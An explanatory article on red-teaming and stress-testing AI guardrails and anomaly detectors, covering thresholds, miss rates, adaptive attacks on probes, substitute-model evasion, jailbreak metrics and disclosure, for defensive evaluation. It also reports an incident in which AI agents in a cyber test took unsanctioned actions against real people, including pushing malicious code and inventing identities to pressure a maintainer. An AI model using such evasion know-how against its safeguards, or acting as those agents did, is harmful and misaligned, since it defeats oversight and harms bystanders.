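# Penetration testing and stress-testing of guardrails and anomaly detectors for machine learning systems

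## What are statistical guardrails and anomaly detectors, and how do they fail?

Many machine learning systems run behind a second statistical model meant to catch problems. A chatbot may have a classifier that blocks requests for help with a weapon, and a company network may have a model of ordinary traffic that raises an alarm when a machine behaves oddly. Organisations test these detectors by attacking them, or by making their working conditions harder, and counting the errors. The practice borrows some methods from penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find and report exploitable weaknesses. Detectors are unusual targets for such a test because they learn the boundary between what to flag and what to allow from data, and they make some errors even when every part works as designed.

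A guardrail is a component that inspects the inputs, outputs or internal activations of an AI system and blocks or escalates what it identifies as harmful. An anomaly detector is a model of normal data or behaviour that flags whatever departs from it by more than a set amount. Anomaly detection is one way to build a guardrail, and *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Most guardrails, however, are classifiers trained on examples of both harmful and harmless content, rather than on normal data alone.

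### What each kind learns

To make a guardrail classifier, engineers collect prompts or answers, have people or other models label each one harmful or harmless, and train a model until its scores separate the two groups. Llama Guard, an open classifier from Meta, started as the general-purpose language model Llama-2-7B. ShieldGemma, a family built on Google's Gemma-2 models, used 15,000 human-annotated examples for training and testing, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The labels reflect a policy about what counts as harmful. One guardrail in the same comparison has a defensive variant that treats borderline material that "needs caution" as unsafe and a permissive variant that treats it as safe. Some apparent errors are therefore disagreements about policy.

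An anomaly detector gets no examples of harm. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the idea to a 1969 definition of outliers as samples that "appear to deviate markedly" from the rest. They point out that someone applying this definition still has to choose a space in which to compare cases, a distance within that space, and how large a deviation counts. Many detectors score a case by its distance from the normal data. Others use its probability under a model of that data, or the error that an autoencoder (a network trained to compress and rebuild normal examples) makes when it rebuilds the case.

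The choice of distance matters a great deal. Ganguly and colleagues turned 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how far each lay from the average safe text. With ordinary straight-line distance, a random toxic text lay farther out than a random safe one about 73% of the time. With the Mahalanobis distance the figure rose to 94%. That distance is

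√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is the embedding of the text, μ the mean of the safe embeddings and Σ their covariance. It counts a step as larger when it runs in a direction in which safe texts rarely vary.

The case for learning only from safe text is that attackers keep inventing attacks unlike those used to train classifiers, whereas modeling normal use requires no assumptions about the form of an attack. This works as long as attacks look unusual. A harmful request in ordinary prose need not be statistically strange, and plenty of harmless requests are, so Ganguly and colleagues' claim that an attack must deviate from natural language to succeed seems too strong. Salehi and colleagues also report that some probability models assign a higher likelihood to abnormal samples than to the normal data they were trained on.

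### Where a detector sits

The simplest place for a guardrail is the input. In the tests in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a guardrail checks each medical query before the language model receives it. If the guardrail judges the query unsafe, the user gets a standard refusal; otherwise the query goes to the model. A second detector can inspect the output as the model writes it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used both in an earlier generation of its guardrail, but testers obtained answers that looked harmless to the output classifier, which could not see the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each part of the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

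A detector can also work from inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the simplest version as

f(S) = (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation vector at token j of a prompt S with n tokens, and w is a vector of weights learned from labelled prompts. Probes are cheap because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues put the cost of one at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate language model.

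Anomaly detectors can use the same activations without the labels. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many kinds of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks.

Account-level monitors score one user's history, so they can catch a series of requests that would each pass alone. Kramár and colleagues name such user-level strategies as a companion to their probes. Other detectors take a whole model as input and check it for backdoors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes backdoor attacks, in which someone with control over the training data or source code plants a pattern that later changes the model's behaviour. The detector's score measures how far the model's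 weights or responses depart from those of clean models.

### From score to action

Whatever its position, a detector turns the case into numbers, computes a score and compares the score with a threshold, the value above which it raises a flag. For a probe, Kramár and colleagues write the comparison as

σ(f(S) + b) > τ

where b is a learned constant, σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the threshold. A flag can block the request, escalate it to a slower and better judge, or merely log it for later review. Escalation makes a looser threshold affordable, because a false alarm at the first stage costs some computation and no user receives a refusal on the strength of it. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds for this. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and a separately prompted Gemini model decides the rest, about 8% of the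 total in one configuration. Anthropic's system likewise sends suspicious exchanges from a cheap probe to a larger classifier.

A detector makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the miss rate is the share of harmful or anomalous cases that it fails to flag. Suppose a guardrail gives these scores to twenty prompts:

- Harmless: 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.58, 0.74
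- Harmful: 0.27, 0.46, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.79, 0.85, 0.90, 0.94, 0.98

| Threshold | Harmless prompts flagged | False positive rate | Harmful prompts missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.45 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 10% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0% | 5 | 50% |

Every row uses the same detector. Raising the threshold flags fewer harmless prompts but lets more attacks through. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the harmful prompt at 0.27 scores lower than four of the harmless ones.

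AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random anomalous case (here, a harmful prompt) above a random normal one. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect detector. In the example, the harmful prompt scores higher in 90 of the 100 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 0.90. Even with this AUROC, a team that wanted to catch at least 95% of harmful prompts would have to catch all ten, and would flag 40% of the harmless ones.

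Ganguly and colleagues report this stricter measure, the false positive rate at 95% detection, alongside AUROC. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, their detector's rate was 2.0%, against 75.2% for the best competing method. The harmless texts came from separate collections of chatbot instructions, so a detector could do well partly by distinguishing tweets from instructions.

Where to put the threshold depends on which error costs more. For an anomaly detector, harmless data alone can settle it. One detector in *DecipherGuard* (2025) scores prompts by perplexity, a number that rises as a language model assigns lower probability to the text:

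PPL(x) = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

where t is the number of tokens. Its threshold, 106, comes from a set of safe prompts and a limit on false positives of about 1%. Cunningham and colleagues also worked from a tolerable rate of refusals: they calibrated their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and their final system flagged 0.05% of a month's production traffic.

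Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of errors. They gave a weight of 50 to false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 to misses, and 2 to false positives on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They chose these weights because real attacks are very rare in the traffic. In the toy example, weighting false positives ten times as much as misses selects the threshold of 0.75 from the table, which lets half the attacks through, while equal weights select 0.45.

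A threshold that works on one set of prompts may not work on another. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) ranked prompts about as well on two successors of a base model as on the base model. But their thresholds did not carry over between datasets, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. By contrast, OpenAI's moderation service in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* raised almost no false alarms but missed 54% of the harmful medical queries.

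### Why good averages do not stop an attacker

All of these rates are averages over cases the tester picked, but an attacker picks their own. If a guardrail misses one harmful prompt in a hundred, and an attacker works out what the missed prompts have in common, the miss rate on that attacker's prompts can approach 100%.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the arithmetic for random testing: a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion. Someone who searches for the failure does not face those odds. Ordinary testing estimates an average loss, and a few hundred samples will do for that. A common measure of robustness is instead

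E[ max L(f(x′), y) ]

where L is the loss when the model f receives the altered input x′ and the right answer is y, and the maximum runs over every alteration that the attacker may make. Nobody can usually compute that maximum exactly. Testers approximate it with the best attack they can find, so a weak attack makes a detector look strong.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for requests about cyberattacks had a weighted error of 2.6% across all their test sets. It flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of plainly worded attacks. When another Gemini model reworded the attacks, the probe missed 42.5% of them. The rewording needed no access to the probe and only one attempt per request, and a grader model checked that the answers were still harmful. Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", which overstates how adaptive single rewrites are, but an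 iterative version that they tried first was not significantly better.

Errors can also concentrate in inputs of a certain length. A plain linear probe in the same study missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks inside very long prompts. This may be because the probe averages over tokens, as in the formula above, and a few harmful tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands.

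It is possible to look for such regions by proof instead of by attack. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, trained three classifiers of toxic text, drew boxes around the activations of 10,000 harmful examples, and asked whether every point in a box scores above the threshold. Because the score rises with a weighted sum of the coordinates, checking the single worst point is enough:

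z_min = Σᵢ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the edges of the box along coordinate i. In every configuration that point fell below the threshold, even when Kezins and colleagues set the threshold low enough to miss no harmful example in their evaluation data. The result is weaker than it sounds. A box has empty corners, some of these boxes also enclosed many harmless examples, and nobody can turn a point in activation space back into a prompt. A hole may correspond to no text that anyone could write. Still, the classifiers' good average scores had given no hint that the holes were there.

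### What the attacker knows

How easily an attacker finds the region of error depends on their knowledge, access and resources. A threat model is a description of these, along with who the attacker is and what they want. NIST distinguishes three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside and can only use it, typically by submitting queries and observing the results. A grey-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data that resembles the training data.

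How much an attacker learns from black-box access varies. Some services return a score, so an attacker can tell whether a change helped even when the attempt fails, while others return only a decision. A hosted chatbot may reveal even less, since a refusal can come from the guardrail or from the model's own training. NIST reports that recent black-box methods evade classifiers with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000, although that figure concerns machine learning classifiers in general and may not hold for a chatbot's guardrail. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and try the same attacks on the real target.

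Carlini and colleagues argue for testing defences against attackers with white-box access, even though few real attackers have it. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. A small secret, such as an encryption key, is acceptable if the defender can easily replace it and attackers cannot extract it through queries. A detector that withstands white-box attacks should also withstand black-box ones, but one that withstands black-box attacks may still fail against white-box ones.

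The red team is the people or programs that act as the attacker in a test. A stress test is broader, and measures how a detector's errors grow as conditions become harder, whether because of an attacker or because the data has changed. In an adaptive attack, the red team designs the attack against the particular detector being tested and revises it in response to that detector. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They reason that existing attacks were developed against existing defences, so an old attack may fail on a new detector for an incidental reason that a modified attack would get around.

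## How does testing a detector differ from a conventional penetration test?

Penetration testers also design their attacks around a particular target and revise them as they learn more about it. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), which NIST published as SP 800-115, describes how they work. Most of the procedure suits a detector well enough, but the findings differ in kind and the owner has to repair them differently.

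### The conventional test

The test has four phases. During planning, the testers and the owner agree on the rules and goals, and management approves the test in writing. Nobody interacts with the system yet.

Discovery begins with finding out which machines respond, what services they offer and which software versions they run. The testers compare these findings with their own knowledge and with databases of known vulnerabilities, such as the US National Vulnerability Database. An automated scanner makes the comparison quickly, but it shows only that a weakness may exist, and Scarfone and colleagues note that scanners raise many false alarms. Manual comparison is slower but can find obscure weaknesses that a scanner misses.

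In the attack phase, testers try to exploit each candidate weakness, and a working exploit confirms it. The exploit often gives them only partial access, which they use to explore the system further, so they alternate between discovery and attack. In most tests, they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any single one.

Reporting happens throughout the test. It starts with the rules of engagement, which state what the testers may do, and continues with logs and periodic reports. The final report describes the vulnerabilities, rates their risk and advises on how to mitigate them.

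Suppose a web shop copies whatever a visitor types into its search box straight into a database query. A tester enters a database command instead of a product name and gets back customer records. The tester can name the page and the field in the report, and can rate the severity by what the records contain. Another tester can send the same request and get the same records. A programmer then adds code to check the input, and the request fails when the tester repeats it. Many of the weaknesses that Scarfone and colleagues list can also be located and removed, including insecure default settings, programs that don't check the length of their input, and files with the wrong permissions.

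### A finding about a detector is an error rate

Suppose a tester finds a harmful prompt that a guardrail lets through. If the owner already knew that the guardrail missed 2% of harmful prompts, one more example adds almost nothing. The owner needs to know what kind of prompt gets through, how often, and at which threshold. For example, the jump in the miss rate of Kramár and colleagues' probe on reworded attacks was more informative than any single reworded prompt could have been.

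An error rate also depends on which inputs the tester tried. Penetration testers take samples too, and Scarfone and colleagues suggest that scanning a few machines can be nearly as effective as scanning thousands, especially if the organisation configures them all alike. Prompts are not standardised in this way, so a sample of them is a poorer guide to the rest.

*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, an organiser's account of a public test of AI systems at the hacker conference DEF CON 32, calls these systems "statistical beasts", which makes their errors hard to prove and document. The organisers therefore asked for reports on a single topic and paid for good ones that showed a violation of the model card, the developer's description of what the model should do. Each report needed a supporting dataset in Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Unlike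 a screenshot of one bad answer, a dataset shows how often the error occurs among the cases tested.

The closest thing in SP 800-115 to a detector test is probably social engineering, in which assessors try to trick employees into revealing information such as passwords. Employees make such mistakes at some rate, and training may lower the rate without bringing it to zero. SP 800-115 asks assessors to report the tactics that failed as well as the ones that worked. A detector test needs the same record because calculating a success rate requires counting the failures too.

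### The same attack may not work twice

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. An input classifier normally gives identical text the same score, but an output classifier scores a new answer each time. A prompt that passes the guardrail can also still fail, because the model may refuse to answer it. Attack success rate is therefore the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal.

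Suppose the input guardrail always passes a certain prompt, the model answers it in 20% of attempts, and the output guardrail misses a quarter of those answers. The attack then succeeds in

0.20 × 0.25 = 5%

of attempts. The owner makes a change that is supposed to stop it, and the tester tries the attack another 20 times without success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing 20 failures with no improvement at all is

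(1 − 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 36%

so the clean retest is weak evidence that the fix worked. The tester would need 59 failures in a row to push that chance below 5%. For the web shop, one failed request said a good deal more. The arithmetic also helps the attacker, who has about a 95% chance of at least one success in 59 attempts if nobody blocks the account first.

### Repairing a detector

In the web shop, the flaw was a line of code that a programmer had written. A machine learning model is shaped by data instead, and a classifier's fault may not lie in any single weight. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University concludes that vulnerabilities in machine learning models are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

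The detector's owner can easily block the exact prompt in the report, but a slight rewording may get around the block. The owner can also lower the threshold to catch more attacks, though this flags more harmless use, or retrain the detector on examples of the new attack.

Retraining a detector to fix one error changes weights that apply to every input, so it can create errors on very different inputs. For example, a toy guardrail might measure how clearly a prompt names a dangerous substance (a) and how strongly it asks for step-by-step instructions (b). It flags any prompt that scores above 3, and the score is initially 2a + b. A tester then reports an attack that avoids naming the substance, and retraining changes the score to a + 2b.

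| Prompt | a | b | Old score | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Openly worded attack | 2 | 2 | 6, flag | 6, flag |
| Attack that avoids naming the substance | 0 | 2 | 2, pass | 4, flag |
| Request for a cake recipe | 0 | 2 | 2, pass | 4, flag |
| Request for help in buying the substance illegally | 2 | 0 | 4, flag | 2, pass |

The guardrail now catches the reported attack, but it also blocks a cake recipe and misses a request that it used to catch. The engineers could avoid the new miss by raising only the weight on b. No choice of weights will separate the recipe from the disguised attack, though, because both have the same two measurements, so the engineers would need to add a third. Real classifiers use many more than two measurements, and retraining one may well reduce both wrongly blocked requests and missed attacks, but the owner has to measure whether it did.

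Patches to ordinary software can also break things, and careful programmers rerun their old tests after a change, but a retest of a detector has to cover more. Repeating the original request and checking that search still works might be enough for the web shop. To retest the guardrail, the tester needs fresh variants of the reported attack, the older attacks that the detector used to stop, and a large sample of harmless traffic.

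### Four kinds of test

People sometimes use "penetration test", "red teaming", "stress test" and "benchmark" for the same piece of work, although these methods are used to answer different questions. Here, a benchmark means a fixed set of attacks and harmless cases, assembled without regard to the detector being tested, together with a rule for scoring the detector.

| Test | Question | Attacker | Output | Stopping rule |
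| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penetration test | Can someone get past the security features, and through which weaknesses? | Authorised testers who use real attackers' methods | Confirmed weaknesses, risk ratings and advice on repairs | The agreed scope or time runs out, or the next step would cause damage |
| Red-team exercise | Can an adversary with a particular goal reach it? | People or programs that act as that adversary and adapt to the target | Goals reached, routes and effort, with the failed attempts | The team reaches its goal or spends its budget |
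| Stress test | How do errors grow as conditions become harder? | Optional, since changed data can supply the difficulty | Error rates at each level of difficulty | The planned levels are complete and the estimates precise enough |
| Benchmark | How does this detector score on the same cases as others? | None during the test; any attacks predate it | A score that allows comparison between detectors | The fixed set of cases runs out |

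A red team that stops at its first success has shown that a route exists, but has learned little about how often it works. Someone measuring that rate should keep testing through successes and failures until the estimate is precise. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps a language model evaluation running where the results are uncertain and stops it where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

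One project can use several of these tests. A red team might discover that a guardrail handles a certain disguise badly. A stress test can then measure the miss rate as the disguise gets heavier, and the owner can keep some of the prompts as a benchmark for later versions. Reporting one of these tests as another is misleading. For instance, an organisation might run an old list of jailbreaks, which are input strategies that make a language model give answers its safeguards should prevent, and call it a red-team exercise even though nobody was trying to beat the particular detector being tested.

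### A spam filter with a vulnerability number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns numbers to publicly known security vulnerabilities. Its definition of a vulnerability requires a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which fits the web shop better than a classifier that is sometimes wrong. Even so, the programme has assigned a number to a weakness in a classifier. According to NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the email security product Proofpoint Email Protection put its scores in message headers. An attacker who collected enough of these scores could train a copy of the classifier and use it to learn how to write emails that the real one scored favourably.

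This is the substitute-model attack that black-box access allows, in which the attacker uses the scores to build the substitute. The entry doesn't give the number of scores required or the share of the resulting emails that got through, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it succeeds.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputed how much the attack would achieve in practice. It said that the copied score was an intermediate value that the product did not use directly to block spam, that Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that the vast majority of customers also ran a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they are relevant because a copied classifier loses value as the original changes. Proofpoint did not provide a measurement of how quickly this happens.

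Proofpoint addressed the leak of scores, whose cause could be located. Scores reached outsiders when another mail system returned a message addressed to a nonexistent recipient. Proofpoint therefore recommended a setting that stops such messages earlier and, optionally, a change that leaves the scores out of the headers. Both changes make the classifier harder to copy, but they don't correct its errors, and an attacker with another source of scores could presumably still exploit those errors.

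The severity rating has the same limit. Proofpoint gave the flaw a base score of 3.7 out of 10, which is low, and INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same number. Proofpoint's breakdown counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, so the rating covers the leaked scores but does not account for malicious email that arrives as a result. The NVD classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison", an odd label for software that revealed too much about its scoring. The case fits the vulnerability system only because the software leaked information in addition to having a statistical weakness.

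### A bug bounty with a success rate

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that create a risk of abuse or harm but may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The company already had a Security Bug Bounty, which had given rewards for 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and may move them between the two.

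One category in the safety programme covers agents, AI systems that take actions for a user, such as browsing the web. A report qualifies if text from an attacker reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. "Reliably" means the behaviour reproduces at least 50% of the time, so an attack can qualify even if it sometimes fails.

A cutoff gives the people sorting reports something they can check, but it is a poor measure of danger. If an attacker plants text on a web page that hijacks one in ten agents, and 1,000 agents read it, about 100 will be hijacked, yet the finding would not qualify. The announcement also sets no minimum number of attempts. Five successes in ten attempts give an observed rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 19% to 81%.

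OpenAI treats general jailbreaks as out of scope, such as those that make a model use rude language or return information that anyone could find with a search engine. It handles some serious cases through private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Flaws outside the listed categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if they give a direct path to user harm and come with "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

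That last condition is close to what a penetration tester means by a finding, which is a fault that someone can fix. It may partly explain why jailbreaks are a poor fit for a public bounty, although OpenAI does not give it as the reason, and the likely volume of trivial reports would be reason enough. OpenAI does accept reports of ways to bypass its anti-automation controls or manipulate the signals it uses to judge whether an account is trustworthy. Controls like these can be statistical detectors themselves, so the programme does not exclude detectors as such. It seems to require a demonstrable effect that OpenAI can act on.

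### Is this just software testing?

Spring and Bawa would find little of this unusual. *AI Red Teaming*, which they wrote for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), treats AI red teaming as part of AI testing and evaluation, itself part of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades. They worry that AI evaluators will build parallel processes and relearn old lessons at some expense.

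They argue that ordinary software has all the features that supposedly set AI apart. Software has long been able to kill people. Flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s. Software also has to cope with unfamiliar conditions, as automatic brakes do on a slick road. And it can be unpredictable. One of the Therac-25 flaws was a race condition, an error that appears when operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce or trace to particular lines of code.

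The race condition shows that conventional findings aren't always neat, but once a programmer finds and properly fixes one, that cause of failure is gone. The owner of a retrained guardrail still expects it to miss some attacks. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, which rules out any general method for deciding non-trivial properties of what programs do. The theorem limits what anyone can prove about software in advance, but it doesn't make software probabilistic, so it adds little to the comparison.

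A detector is comparable to a car's brakes. Brake designers have to consider how likely various road conditions are and leave a margin of safety, and nobody expects a single fix to reduce the stopping distance to zero. But road conditions don't depend on how good a car's brakes are, whereas an attacker looks for the inputs that a detector handles worst.

A CSET essay describes a competition at an earlier DEF CON where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. In most challenges, participants tried to coax a model into bad behaviour, such as confidently stating a wrong answer to a maths problem. A cybersecurity red team tries to break into a system as a real attacker would, whereas typing prompts may involve no break-in. According to CSET, some experts consider prompting closer to boundary or stress testing of software.

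The word "boundary" suits a guardrail because the tester is trying to find where it starts letting harmful inputs through. But the comparison doesn't fully describe a determined attacker. Someone who pursues a particular harmful answer and revises each attempt after a refusal is behaving like an intruder, even if their only tool is a text box. Whether prompting counts as red teaming seems to depend on how the tester goes about it. An adaptive search for a way past a weapons classifier is clearly an attack, but the competition's maths challenge is hard to call one.

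CSET worries that a narrow focus on prompts leaves out security. Attackers can also steal a model, tamper with its training data or extract private data through a connected tool. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have described their AI red teaming more broadly, and CSET notes that their accounts include adversarial security testing of the underlying models as well as of applications that take prompts.

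The two positions are not far apart. Both treat red teaming as one part of a larger testing process, and Spring and Bawa allow that tools and technical details differ for AI. Their case for how to organise the work is persuasive, but treating the results as ordinary bugs would be a mistake. A team could close a ticket for every reported bypass without learning whether the miss rate had fallen.

### What carries over

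Written authorisation matters at least as much for detectors as for networks. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful requests to a chatbot looks just like an attacker, and the provider's account-level monitors may treat the tester as one. The rules of engagement should state which harmful outputs the testers may try to obtain, who may see those outputs, and when to stop.

Logs should record every attempt along with the versions and thresholds in use, so that they identify the exact system tested. Scarfone and colleagues warn that test copies usually differ from production systems, and that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result. A copy of a guardrail with a different threshold, or without the monitor for repeated attempts, has different error rates from the one in production.

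Scope means keeping the test away from people who have not agreed to it and from their systems. Scarfone and colleagues tell assessors to verify that the public addresses on their target list belong to the organisation before they start. Staying within scope is harder when an AI agent carries out the attack, as AISI discovered in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models, on simulated networks with open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

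AISI ran these tests to measure what the models could do in a cyberattack, not to test guardrails, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The lesson about scope still applies to guardrail tests. Nobody had told the agents to avoid social engineering, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. It then announced finer controls on network traffic in its cyber tests and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. Internet access would need a justification instead of being granted by default, and AISI would check that each task has a solution within its scope. On 1 October 2026 AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

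The practice of disclosing vulnerabilities carries over from conventional penetration testing in principle, but the reporting channels are patchy. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, even though a company that learns of one can usually implement a fix. Professional Security reports that AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have drawn up principles for bounty and disclosure programmes that deal specifically with safeguard bypasses.

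Publication is the part of conventional disclosure that works least well for detectors. An article about the flaw in the web shop's search box is no use against that shop once the flaw is patched, but a published jailbreak may still help someone find a variant that works on a retrained guardrail. A researcher can reduce that risk by giving the company the working prompts and publishing only the general kind of attack, the system versions, and the success rates before and after the fix.

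## What does a stress test measure?

Success rates before and after a fix show whether the fix worked, but not how long an attacker would need to find another way through or how much the attacker would gain from it. The six measures below cover most of what testers report, and each informs a different decision. Here, a break is an attack that meets the study's own criterion for success.

| Measure | Formula | Decision |
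| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss rate at a fixed false positive rate | Harmful cases below the threshold ÷ all harmful cases, at the threshold that flags a chosen share of harmless cases | Which detector to deploy |
| Attack success rate | Attempts that reach the goal ÷ all attempts | Whether the whole system is safe enough, or whether a fix helped |
| Breaks per thousand attempts | 1,000 × breaks ÷ attempts | Which system held up better when testers spent unequal effort |
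| Time to first break | Hours of work before the first break | Whether the defence would outlast the attackers in the threat model |
| Breadth of a break | Target questions that one strategy answers ÷ all target questions | How urgently to repair the hole |
| Usefulness of what got through | Score of the answer obtained ÷ score of an unprotected model's answer | Whether the break matters |

Two miss rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate, because moving the threshold trades one error for the other. Production guardrails run at very low false positive rates, which take a lot of harmless data to measure. At a rate of 0.05%, 2,000 harmless exchanges produce one false flag on average, which is too few to set a threshold by, while 200,000 produce about 100.

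Published attack success rates often depart from the formula in the table. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that these rates are usually shares of goals, not of attempts. A goal is a harmful request that the attacker wants the model to answer, and a study may count it as reached if any of many attempts works. The requests can also be poorly chosen. One published set of 160 "harmful" prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy.

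Cunningham and colleagues report breaks per thousand attempts because their red teams had spent unequal effort on the systems they compared. This rate depends heavily on how the testers work. If a tester sends a hundred small variations on an attack that has no chance of working, the denominator grows by a hundred and the system looks stronger.

Time to first break is closer to what an attacker cares about, but testers who never succeed complicate the average. Say three testers break a guardrail after 10, 20 and 30 hours, and seven others give up after 40 hours each. The three successes average 20 hours. If breaks arrive at a constant rate, though, a better estimate of the average time divides all the hours worked by the number of breaks:

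(10 + 20 + 30 + 7 × 40) / 3 ≈ 113 hours

The constant rate is itself doubtful, because people improve with practice and tend to find the easiest holes first.

A jailbreak that gets a model to answer one target question out of eight is less urgent to fix than one that gets it to answer all eight, and an answer full of errors may be useless. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful only if it covers at least half as many checklist points as the answer from a model without safeguards. This comparison is useful because jailbreaks often make answers worse. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and to 49% under another.

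Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that scores usefulness, breadth, the effort needed to turn the jailbreak into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, but a jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0 whatever its other scores. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found it in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Every scanner detects the flaw today, so the same output now gets level 0.

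### One attempt and one attacker

A small success rate per attempt can be a large one per attacker, as in the earlier example of an attack that worked 5% of the time. In general, if each of k independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The 63% is the relevant number for a provider worried about one determined person with a script.

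Comparing success rates with different k, the number of answers drawn per prompt, can be badly misleading. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack on Llama 2 13B and 31% for another. The 89% attack drew 392 answers per prompt under varied settings and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. The 31% attack used the model's weights to optimise each prompt over 500 steps, then took a single answer. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 answers, so the higher rate may be due more to the number of attempts than to the method.

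They also sent Llama 2 7B the 160 prompts mentioned above, unaltered, 50 times each. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak in the study that introduced the set. The two studies used different graders, and some of the prompts are barely harmful. Still, a new jailbreak should have to outperform repeating the unaltered prompt, and many studies don't check whether it does.

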